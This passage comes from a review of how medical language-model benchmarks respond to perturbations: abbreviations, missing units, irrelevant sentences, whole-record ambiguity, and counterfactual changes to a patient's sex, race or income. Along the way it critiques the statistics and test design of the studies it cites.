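| Models know the pairs but don't use them | Scores recover when the model first writes down the generic names |

Several causes could act at once, so the tester would need to run all four comparisons on the same models. Repeated runs of the original questions would again be the control.

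Such a test would have to be larger than the first one. Suppose that after the swap, a current model misses 14 of the 726 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answers 7 it had previously missed. Its accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, with a p-value of 0.19. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require roughly 2,400 questions. MedMCQA has enough questions, but physicians would have to check every swap for the six faults and for brand names with their own dose limits.

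## Abbreviations, units and irrelevant text in clinical notes

Unlike most drug brand names, an abbreviation can have several unrelated meanings. In a clinical note, "CP" may mean chest pain, cleft palate or cerebral palsy. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) cites a patient whom clinicians believed for four years to have cerebral palsy because they had misread "CP" in an early note, where it meant cleft palate.

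Clinical notes are full of short forms, unlike exam questions, which spell most terms out. Grossman Liu, Grossman and colleagues (2021), in *A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing*, report that abbreviations make up 30% to 50% of the words in clinical text, compared with less than 1% in news. Time pressure is the main reason. According to *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, documentation seems to have taken hospital staff longer since electronic records arrived, so they write more briefly. Notes also omit units and include details irrelevant to the diagnosis. Researchers have turned all three habits into perturbations.

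### Short forms with one meaning and with several

Grossman Liu and colleagues merged eight lists into a database of 104,057 abbreviations. About 23% had more than one meaning. "PA" had 142, including physician assistant, psoriatic arthritis and Pennsylvania. The invented examples below differ in what a reader needs in order to understand them.

| Kind of short form | Example | What settles the meaning |
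|---|---|---|
| One usual meaning | "Pt has HTN" | Basic familiarity with medical writing |
| One meaning, rare outside hospitals | "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) | Experience of reading notes |
| Several meanings, clear in context | "CP on exertion, relieved by rest" | The rest of the sentence |
| Several meanings, unclear in context | "History of CP" | Another document, or the person who wrote it |

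Shortening the term preserves its meaning in the first three rows. In the last row it removes information, which causes a key shift if the correct answer depends on that information.

Clinicians often don't understand each other's abbreviations. In one study that Harshe and colleagues cite, first-year doctors understood 57% of 30 acronyms from surgical notes, nurses understood 30% and dietitians 21%. An abbreviation can therefore be common in real notes even though many readers are unsure what it means.

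### Three edits to the same 512 cases

*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared abbreviations with two other edits. The study used 512 MedQA cases that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so models had to write the diagnosis. Nine open models answered every version of each case three times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the key.

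For the abbreviation edit, a program replaced terms with short forms that Grossman Liu and colleagues had taken from notes at Vanderbilt University's hospital. For the rewriting edit, Claude put each case into an informal, spoken style. For the third edit, Claude wrote ten sentences about the patient's hobbies, job or home life, and a program inserted them at random between the original sentences. The table shows each model's original accuracy and the change in percentage points after each edit.

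| Model | Original | Abbreviations | Informal rewriting | Ten irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | −1.8 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | −0.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | −2.0 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | −3.1 | −3.6 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | −3.6 | −3.1 | −5.6 |
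| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | −3.0 | −3.4 | −9.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | −1.4 | +1.3 | −6.5 |
| Average | 54.6% | −2.1 | −2.1 | −4.3 |

Irrelevant sentences did the most harm to seven of the nine models. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and MedGemma 27B, which lost slightly more from abbreviations and from rewriting.

Cai and colleagues report statistically significant falls for six models when irrelevant sentences are added and for four models with each of the other edits. Their p-values match a test that treats three runs of 512 cases as 1,536 independent answers and ignores the pairing between the original and edited versions of each case, so it is unclear which of the smaller falls are real. The 9.4-point fall would be significant even if each case were counted only once.

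Cai and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that large drops in score may reveal models that had memorized the questions. Rewriting the questions lowered scores by 2.1 points on average, even though it changed nearly all the wording. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered scores by twice as much while leaving the original wording in place.

### Which abbreviations the program used

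The five most common substitutions were "w" for "with", "pt" for "patient", "bld" for "blood", "bp" for "blood pressure" and "dx" for "diagnosis". These appear many times in most models' training data, and a word like "with" seldom affects a diagnosis. The small average fall is therefore evidence that models can handle common abbreviations, but not that they can interpret ambiguous ones.

The program also made some substitutions that no clinician would make. In Vanderbilt's notes, "bp" always meant blood pressure, but "tm" meant temperature only 2.6% of the time, "si" meant signs 3% of the time and "doe" meant "does" 0.8% of the time. In ordinary notes, SI usually means suicidal ideation and DOE means dyspnoea on exertion (breathlessness during effort). The program would change "He does not smoke" to "He doe not smoke". The paper lists the most common substitutions with their counts, and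 about 23% of those replacements used a short form that usually meant something else at Vanderbilt. Some are harmless, such as using "abd" for "abdominal" when it usually means "abdomen", but others produce clinically implausible text.

The paper's sample case is about a 61-year-old man whose kidneys are failing two weeks after a heart catheterization. The program changed "Two weeks" to "ll wks", which obscures the interval between the procedure and the illness.

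A clinician would probably have caught this, but the appendix doesn't mention a clinician checking the abbreviations, even though the abstract calls the perturbations "clinician-validated". One specialist reviewed the irrelevant sentences in 51 cases, another reviewed the rewriting in 51 cases, and neither found any faults. But if 5.7% of all cases were faulty, a random sample of 51 would still have no faulty cases about one time in twenty. That fault rate would be larger than any drop the rewriting caused.

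The rewritten sample case contains two changes that a reviewer could easily overlook. The original gives the man's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 4.2 mg/dL. The rewritten version has "creatinine quite high at 4.2", which drops the unit and adds an interpretation.

### Why irrelevant sentences do more harm

Ten extra sentences also make a case longer, and length alone might lower a model's accuracy. To test this, Cai and colleagues replaced every character of the added sentences with blank space. They also varied the number and position of the sentences. The table shows the accuracy of the two models they used.

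| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Blank space of equal length | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five, scattered | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten, scattered | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten, in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |

Blank space made almost no difference, so the content of the sentences seems to matter more than their length. The control is imperfect because a model may process a long run of spaces as only a few tokens, which would make the blank version shorter than it looks. But ten sentences hurt Llama's performance no more than five did, which also suggests that length isn't the main cause. Scattering the sentences through the case did more harm than putting them together.

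One sentence added to the sample case mentions that the man recently had granite countertops installed. Llama reasoned that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma, and diagnosed a kidney complication of that disease. Gpt-oss-120b treated the countertops as irrelevant and correctly concluded that cholesterol had broken loose during the catheterization and blocked vessels in the kidneys. Silica dust is a hazard for people who cut stone, but this patient only had the countertops installed. An "irrelevant" sentence can therefore have a real medical association, so a reviewer has to check each added sentence to rule this out.

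The exam format may encourage such mistakes. When Vishwanath and colleagues added a patient's joke about a novel as twisted as "single-stranded DNA", GPT-4o's response described it as a hint and selected the virus with single-stranded DNA. Treating an odd detail as a clue is sensible in a licensing exam, where most details are there for a reason, but it would be a poor strategy for a transcript of a real visit. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which less than 20% of the words in medical conversations were medically significant.

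The harm an irrelevant sentence does depends heavily on how the tester chose it. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b write eight candidate sentences for each wrong option. Each candidate was about someone other than the patient or used a medical term as a joke or metaphor. The researchers kept the candidate that pushed gpt-oss-120b furthest towards a wrong answer. The table combines their results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of Cai and colleagues.

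| One added sentence | Answer format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About everyday life | Free text | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Using a term from a wrong option, from the set by Vishwanath and colleagues | Four options | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| The most misleading of many candidates | Four options | 61.7% | 40.7% |

The last row is a worst-case test because the added sentences were selected for their power to mislead. Such sentences are much rarer in clinical care than a remark about a kitchen. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of these questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer, so changed answers probably don't explain the result. The everyday sentence may also have done less harm because the free-text format has no wrong options for a stray word to suggest.

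When Hong and colleagues prevented four models from using the added sentence in their internal calculations, average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the original level, so the models still had the medical knowledge they needed. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information didn't help in this study or in that of Vishwanath and colleagues. The method that gives *EXCISE* its name predicts which sentence to block. It recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points of accuracy in three small models but lowered accuracy on unaltered questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points, because it sometimes blocked a real finding. With these gains and losses, it would raise overall accuracy only if sentences this misleading appeared in more than about 7% to 11% of cases, depending on the model.

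Most of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models. Neither *EXCISE* nor the study by Cai and colleagues included the strongest proprietary models. In the 2025 tests by Vishwanath and colleagues, sentences about other people's illnesses lowered accuracy by 3.7% on average for proprietary models and 10.6% for general open ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the least affected.

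### Abbreviations beside numbers

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion about abbreviations in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* Their test, ClinicNumRobBench, has 1,624 questions about the vital signs of 200 hospital patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of measurements. A question might ask for one reading, a calculation, the time of the highest reading or the number of times the heart rate was too high. Each question comes with the same measurements in three formats: structured data, a standard sentence, and wording taken from real notes.

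All 17 models did worse on counting questions with the note-style wording than with the standard sentence. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 62.2% on counting, but only from 100% to 98.8% on finding a single reading. The note-style text was also nearly three times as long, so the drop can't be attributed to abbreviations alone. Some of the text also contained errors. In a check of 100 samples, 96% had the right values in the right places. If 4% of sets of measurements contained an error, a patient with 20 sets would have a 56% chance of at least one. Such errors could change the correct count without changing the answer key, and would affect counting much more than finding one reading.

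Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to isolate the abbreviations. They started from the standard sentence and shortened the names of the vital signs ("hr" for "heart rate"), removed the units, or did both. They tested 14 models on the 201 counting questions.

| Model | Full names and units | Short names | No units | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.8% | 33.3% | 39.8% | 30.8% |
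| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.7% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 26.9% | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 30.9% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 46.4% | 43.0% | 45.1% | 41.6% |

Abbreviating names lowered scores by 3.5 points on average. Removing units lowered them by 1.4 points, or about three questions, and changing the punctuation between a name and its value lowered them slightly more, by about 1.8 points. These figures support only part of the paper's conclusion that abbreviations and missing units are the main causes of error and that punctuation has a negligible effect.

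The two studies differ mainly in their tasks. A diagnosis usually rests on several clues, so a model can misread one and still get the answer right. In the sample case from Cai and colleagues, "tm is 38C" is still recognizable as a temperature, and the diagnosis depends more on the biopsy. To answer a counting question, however, the model must match every number to the right vital sign, and one mistake can make the count wrong. If a model misreads 1% of the sets of measurements and each error changes the count, it will get the right total for a patient with 50 sets only about 60% of the time.

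The two tests' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Abbreviations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.0 points in both tests. Among the stronger models, gpt-oss-120b lost 1.8 points on diagnosis and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3 on counting. The large losses in the numerical test came mainly from models with about 4 billion parameters.

### A blood sugar of 25

Vital signs are a lenient test of missing units because readers can usually infer the unit. Clinicians record blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, so "BP 120/70" is clear, and a living patient with a temperature of 38 must have been measured in Celsius. Some laboratory values are different. Here is an invented case:

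*A 24-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes is drowsy. Her blood glucose is 25 mmol/L. Does she need glucose or insulin?*

When the note includes the unit and gives the patient's glucose as 25 mmol/L, the answer is insulin, along with fluids and urgent tests. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, while the United States uses mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL. Her level is about 450 mg/dL, which is far too high. If the note had said 25 mg/dL, her level would be about 1.4 mmol/L, so she would need glucose immediately, and insulin could kill her.

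Removing the unit leaves "Her blood glucose is 25", which fits both emergencies. The safe response is to ask for the unit or repeat the measurement at once. A test that still accepts only "insulin" would penalize the safe response, unless something else in the note, such as an earlier reading with its unit, resolves the doubt.

*Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini roughly this question, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None asked for the unit, and they disagreed about whether the level was dangerously low or high. These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the question with their successors.

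A missing unit is most dangerous when the number is plausible in more than one unit. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies errors in medical calculations, gives the example of a model putting a creatinine of 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL. A careful reader could catch that mistake without seeing the unit, because 134 mg/dL is far higher than doctors see in patients. But a glucose of 25 is plausible in both mg/dL and mmol/L, so the reader could not infer the unit from the number. A tester could therefore use only laboratory values that are plausible in more than one unit.

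### Which short forms models know

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked whether models learn an abbreviation by seeing it often in training. They used two sets of questions, one with 59 ambiguous acronyms in 5,887 snippets from real notes. The other, MedLingo, has 100 short forms from hospital discharge notes, with very little context so that the surrounding text doesn't reveal the answer.

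The study estimated how often each ambiguous acronym appeared in a model's training data by counting the documents in public training collections that contained both the acronym and its full form. A model then checked a sample of these documents to exclude false matches, such as a page where "CA" means California and the word "cancer" appears elsewhere. Models did better on acronyms with higher counts. The rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.72, where 1 would mean that accuracy and frequency put the acronyms in the same order.

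Frequency in hospital notes correlated only weakly with frequency in training data (rank correlation 0.15). The table gives four examples, using Dolma, the collection that Gallifant and colleagues also searched.

| Short form | Meaning | Uses in one hospital's discharge notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact (normal eye movements) | 179,351 | 875 |
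| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain tumour | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "AVSS" wrong. Claude scored 96% on MedLingo overall, compared with 83% for Llama 3.3 70B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably know most of these terms.

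Ambiguous acronyms may still cause trouble. Llama 3.3 70B expanded 76% of them correctly, even when given a snippet of the note. Jia and colleagues didn't test Claude on this set because Claude's training data might have included the questions. They tested only whether models could expand a short form, not whether a mistake would change a diagnosis or treatment.

### Errors in whole records

Real records contain all these difficulties at once, along with documents that contradict each other. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on unedited records from 25 heart patients. The models answered 232 questions that hospital staff normally answer for a US heart registry. Before seeing the models' answers, two trained staff members sorted the questions by how much ambiguity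 and clinical reasoning they involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Kind of question | Number | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Was a drug given, or did an event occur? | 62 | 96.1% |
| Does the patient have a condition? | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and physical measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
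| When did an event happen? | 4 | 62.0% |

The lowest figure, for "ambiguity", rests on four questions about timing and has little to do with abbreviations. The models did worst on the patient's time of arrival (20%), which can differ between the ambulance, triage and nursing notes. The two staff members agreed on about 98% of all answers, so people could find an answer to most questions. The models declined to answer only 1% of the time, although they were instructed to decline when unsure.

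Irrelevant text may have contributed to the fall. For most questions the models received only a selection of relevant documents, but for arrival and discharge times they received the whole record. The study didn't alter the records, so its results can't separate the effect of the extra documents from the difficulty of the question. A perturbation test could separate them by giving a model the arrival-time question twice, once with the full record and once with only the documents that mention the time. Two of the study's four authors work for the company that conducted it, and the other two advise that company.

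### Choosing abbreviations to test

An abbreviation is worth testing if clinicians use it often, models misread it, and the mistake could change a patient's care. There is separate evidence for each of these conditions, but no study has combined it.

Hospital notes can supply the counts if someone also records what the abbreviation means each time. One hospital's counts may not apply elsewhere. For example, Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" means Alcoholics Anonymous on a Florida hospital's list of approved acronyms but acute appendectomy on an Idaho hospital's list. A quick test that asks models to expand abbreviations, such as MedLingo, can then identify the terms that current models get wrong.

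Reports of past errors show which misreadings caused harm or nearly did. Harshe and colleagues cite 29,974 errors involving abbreviations that US staff reported to a national medication programme between 2004 and 2006, 4.7% of the total. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, bans "MS" because it can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. Such reports cover people's mistakes, and software may make different ones. Harshe and colleagues describe an AI scribe that transcribed "BBL", a light treatment for facial skin, as "Brazilian Butt Lift".

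The most direct experiment would take a real clinical note and spell out one of its abbreviations, the reverse of Cai and colleagues' edit, which added abbreviations to an exam question. Clinicians with access to the full record would first establish what each abbreviation means. If the model's answer improves by more than it varies between repeated runs, the abbreviation was causing errors. This test avoids invented abbreviations like "ll wks" because a clinician wrote the abbreviated version.

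The tester should also combine abbreviations with missing units, since a unit can clarify an abbreviation and vice versa. "MS 2 g IV" must be magnesium sulfate, because 2 grams of morphine would be a massive overdose. "MS 2 mg IV" is almost certainly morphine. "MS 2 IV" could be either, so the correct response is to ask whoever wrote it.

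## Changing the patient's sex, race or income

Changing "man" to "woman" in a medical question changes the patient, whereas substituting a brand name or an abbreviation changes only the wording. Fairness researchers change the patient on purpose to test whether a model follows a principle they call counterfactual fairness, which is that an irrelevant difference between patients shouldn't change the decision.

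Tests that change the patient's sex, race or income have produced conflicting results. A 2025 study of emergency cases found that models treated some groups very differently, while a 2026 study of pain treatment found no reliable difference by race or sex. The results conflict partly because the studies compared different things, and partly because it is unclear when an attribute is irrelevant.

### One patient or two

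A direct sex swap can leave both versions of a question plausible. A 58-year-old with a cough from lisinopril is an ordinary patient whether man or woman, and a clinician could send either version. Chang and colleagues call the swap implausible because no patient's sex changes that way. That objection would be strong if both versions appeared in one conversation, but researchers normally give the model each version in a fresh conversation, where it has no access to the other.

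The 2026 paper *Beyond Accuracy* contains an example of the two-patient reading. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, gave a plausibility score of 5 out of 5 to a bowel disease case in which a 24-year-old man was replaced with a 24-year-old woman. The score probably reflects whether such a woman could exist, while Chang and colleagues considered whether such a change could happen. Whether the woman could exist matters more for a counterfactual pair.

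The objection still applies when the swap muddles the text. The same paper placed short patient descriptions in front of exam questions that often already described a patient. One of the resulting questions began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma 27B changed its answer to that question for four of the six descriptions, but nobody can tell whether it was reacting to race, sex, age or the muddled sentence.

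A label can also be unusual without contradicting anything. Doctors seldom write that a patient with a sprained ankle has a high income, and a model may treat the unusual detail as a clue. Comparing "high income" with "low income" is therefore better than comparing it with no label, because both texts then contain the same kind of unusual detail.

### When the answer should differ

Age and sex change the probability of many diseases. Lupus, an immune disease that can cause joint pain and rashes, is roughly nine times as common in women as in men. The table shows how this difference affects a diagnosis. Its numbers are invented, apart from the nine-to-one ratio.

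| Evidence | Probability of lupus, woman | Probability of lupus, man |
|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Suggestive findings, which multiply the odds by 50 | 31% | 5% |
| Near-conclusive findings, which multiply the odds by 5,000 | 98% | 83% |

A patient's sex matters most to a diagnosis when the other evidence is weak. If the findings only suggest lupus, a model could reasonably put it high on a woman's list of diagnoses and lower on a man's, but if they are nearly conclusive, lupus should come first for both.

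Sex can also decide which test is most urgent, as in this invented case:

*A 26-year-old woman has had sharp pain in the lower right abdomen since this morning and feels faint. Which test should come first: a colonoscopy, a CT scan of the abdomen, a pregnancy test or a stool culture?*

A woman of childbearing age with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can rupture and bleed fatally. A man with the same symptoms needs a CT scan, because appendicitis is a likely cause. A model is therefore right to switch from the pregnancy test to the scan when the patient's sex changes, and a fairness test that counts every changed answer as bias would wrongly penalize it. If the patients were 66, both would need the scan.

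In the next invented case, a changed answer would be unjustified:

*A 50-year-old man with a low income has the worst headache of his life, which reached full strength within a minute. Should he have a CT scan of the head today?*

He needs the scan because he may be bleeding around the brain. His income has no bearing on whether a blood vessel has burst, so a model that recommends the scan only for a rich man treats the poor man unfairly. Income could still matter to a later question, such as which blood-pressure drug he can afford. Whether an attribute is relevant depends on the question as well as the patient.

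### Race as a clinical input

Race is harder to classify because it often stands in for something else, such as ancestry, skin colour or living conditions. For example, doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood, and a widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. If the formula gave a White patient an estimate of 18, it gave a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex an estimate of 21. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so only the White patient qualified.

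In 2021, researchers published formulas that estimate kidney function without using race, and these are now recommended. A Black patient and a White patient with the same creatinine, age and sex should now get the same estimate, which was not the case with the old formulas. A model that still applies the race multiplier is out of date. The new formulas do include sex, so a man and a woman with the same creatinine and age should still get different estimates.

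In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) found the multiplier in an answer by Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model. Most of their raters didn't report bias in answers that recommended the older calculators.

### Emergency cases with 31 labels

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, 31 with a label such as Black, unhoused or high-income and one without. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six for each combination of case, version and model.

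*LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025) reports that the researchers compared each model's answers to the labelled versions with physicians' recommendations and with the model's own answers to the unlabelled case. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients with high incomes, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

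In one study, models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times too often. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes this as a comparison with other groups, but the study's abstract compares the models' recommendations with clinical need. These two ratios can differ widely. Suppose physicians would refer 5% of patients for an assessment, while a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients and 32% of those labelled gay. The model refers gay patients 6.4 times as often as physicians would, but only 1.6 times as often as it refers unlabelled patients. The larger ratio is partly due to the model referring everyone too often.

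The differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But repeated answers to the same 1,000 cases aren't independent, and with 1.7 million outputs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. A hospital needs to know how large each difference is, in percentage points, between two labelled patients.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the complaint. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used 100 synthetic emergency cases and found that models recommended mental health referral less often for some marginalized groups. The gaps shrank when the cases contained clearer clinical detail. A developer who used the first study to correct for over-referral could therefore make care for dizziness worse.

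### Older results and other attributes

An influential earlier study, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, diagnosing, planning care and assessing patients. GPT-4 often wrote teaching cases that exaggerated the link between a disease and a demographic group. It also recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients than for White ones. A 2025 review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, includes this finding alongside studies that found little or no racial bias. The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the model several times.

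*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but fewer by education. One model, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. Income and insurance may affect a transfer decision if a hospital refuses patients who can't pay, but they don't change how much pain a patient is in.

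### One answer in five

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. The researchers made six versions of each question, each describing the patient as male or female and as White, Black or Hispanic, and compared each model's answers with its answer to the question without the added description. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

This figure is weak evidence of bias. It compares answers to a question with and without an added sentence, so it includes the effect of adding any sentence, and some of the added sentences contradicted the case. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, and small models often change their answers at that setting even when the question stays the same. The paper doesn't report how often that happened. A fairer test would compare the answers for the White man with those for the Black man and subtract the variation between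 repeated runs.

The paper's results for individual models are also hard to interpret. They range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. Their average is 36%, but it should be 20.3% because each model had 900 comparisons. The paper doesn't explain the difference. No clinician checked whether the changed answers were worse or whether sex was relevant to the questions.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) first wrote 50 cases in which, according to standard texts and guidelines, sex shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. The researchers combined ten runs per version into one list.

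At a temperature of 0.5, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. A pair counted as different even if only the fifth diagnosis differed. The paper's overlap scores imply that when the lists differed, it was usually by one or two of the five diagnoses.

Randomness probably explains some of this too. GPT-4o mini's average overlap score for the same patients fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The researchers didn't compare two lists for the same man, each built from ten new runs. If those lists also differed in 60% of cases, the patient's sex would explain little of the difference.

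### Stating race or implying it with a name

A model may answer fairly when a question says "Black" because developers train models to handle such words carefully, but in real notes a name may be the only clue to a patient's background. In one experiment, employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names less often than applicants with the same résumés and White-sounding names, and a model could have learned a similar bias.

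Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, presented each case with eight patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One version stated the patient's race and sex, and the other gave only a name. They used two names per group so they could check whether a difference came from the group or from one unusual name. They compared every patient with a White man in the same case, using the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as far as possible.

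Their first study used four open models and six pain cases. The second used 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by clinicians. These included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, about 69 would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. When Young and Matthews corrected within each model, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients.

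The evidence on opioids is less conclusive. The first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended them. In one group of real emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The study could have missed a bias as large as that 11-point gap.

If models give the same answers for different names, the result is also ambiguous. They may have inferred the patient's race without it affecting their answers, or they may not have inferred it. A tester could check by asking the models separately which group each name suggests. Names also suggest other things, such as age and social class, so a difference in answers between two names wouldn't necessarily be due to race. Young and Matthews cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only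 partly overlapping ways.

These results conflict with the Mount Sinai study less than they seem to. Young and Matthews tested race and sex in patients whose main problem was pain, while the Mount Sinai team also tested housing, income and sexual orientation in general emergency cases. A triage study that Young and Matthews cite found harmful changes in priority when notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. The studies disagree most about race, and there is stronger evidence that social circumstances change a model's answers.

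### Asking raters whether the ideal answers differ

Pfohl and colleagues had raters consider whether a changed detail should affect the answer. Their collection, EquityMedQA, includes pairs of questions that differ in a patient's identity, illness or location. Before judging a pair of answers for bias, raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to the question "Do the ideal answers to these questions differ?" They then described how Med-PaLM 2's actual answers differed and decided whether the pair showed bias.

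The order matters because the same difference between answers can be a fault in one pair of questions and correct in another. Some pairs were about how to estimate kidney function in patients of different races, where the ideal answers are the same. Others changed the patient's location, which can change the most likely infection and therefore the ideal answer. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content, but there was no clear relationship when they thought the ideal answers were different.

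Three physicians and three health equity experts rated each of 102 pairs written by people. The table shows how much they agreed on whether the ideal answers differed. The first column is calculated from the published kappa.

| Raters | Agreement between two raters | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Health equity experts | 50% | 0.26 | −0.07 |

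Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess would choose each of the three replies equally often and so agree a third of the time. For the physicians, that gives (0.644 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from how often raters actually chose each reply. By that measure, agreement was somewhat above chance among the physicians but not among the equity experts.

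Some of the disagreement may come from how the question pairs were written. One pair compares breast cancer risk for a White woman and a Black man, which changes race and sex together. Another, from a separate set written by a model, is about a heart transplant for "a middle eastern patient" and for "a mixed-race elderly non-binary patient". The ideal answers to that pair may well differ because only one patient is described as elderly. The answers were also long and open-ended, so a rater could decide that the ideal answer for one group should mention barriers to care even if the medical advice was the same. The equity experts were more likely than the physicians to judge that the ideal answers differed.

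The physicians also worked quickly, taking a median of about a minute per item across all the study's tasks. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about skin thickness in Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported bias.

### What pairs miss

A counterfactual pair changes one attribute, but attributes are correlated among real patients. Suppose 20% of a hospital's Black patients and 5% of its White patients are homeless, and a model gives too low a priority to 10% of homeless patients and 2% of everyone else, whatever their race. The model then makes this mistake with 3.6% of Black patients and 2.4% of White patients. A test that changes only race would find no difference, although Black patients suffer the error 1.5 times as often. Only a test that changes housing, or a comparison of errors across the hospital's real patients, would reveal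 the problem.

Comparing paired patients also can't reveal care that is equally poor for both. Young and Matthews found that the White man used for comparison received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. The two configurations can't both be right about the same cases, but either could pass a fairness test if it treated other patients the same way it treated him.

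Giving the same answer for patients of different races can be a mistake. A question in EquityMedQA describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly breathless while the oxygen monitor keeps showing 98%. These monitors tend to read too high in people with dark skin, so the doctor should measure oxygen directly in arterial blood. A model that relies on the monitor for both a Black and a White patient would pass a test that checks only whether its two answers match, and might miss that the Black patient is short of oxygen.

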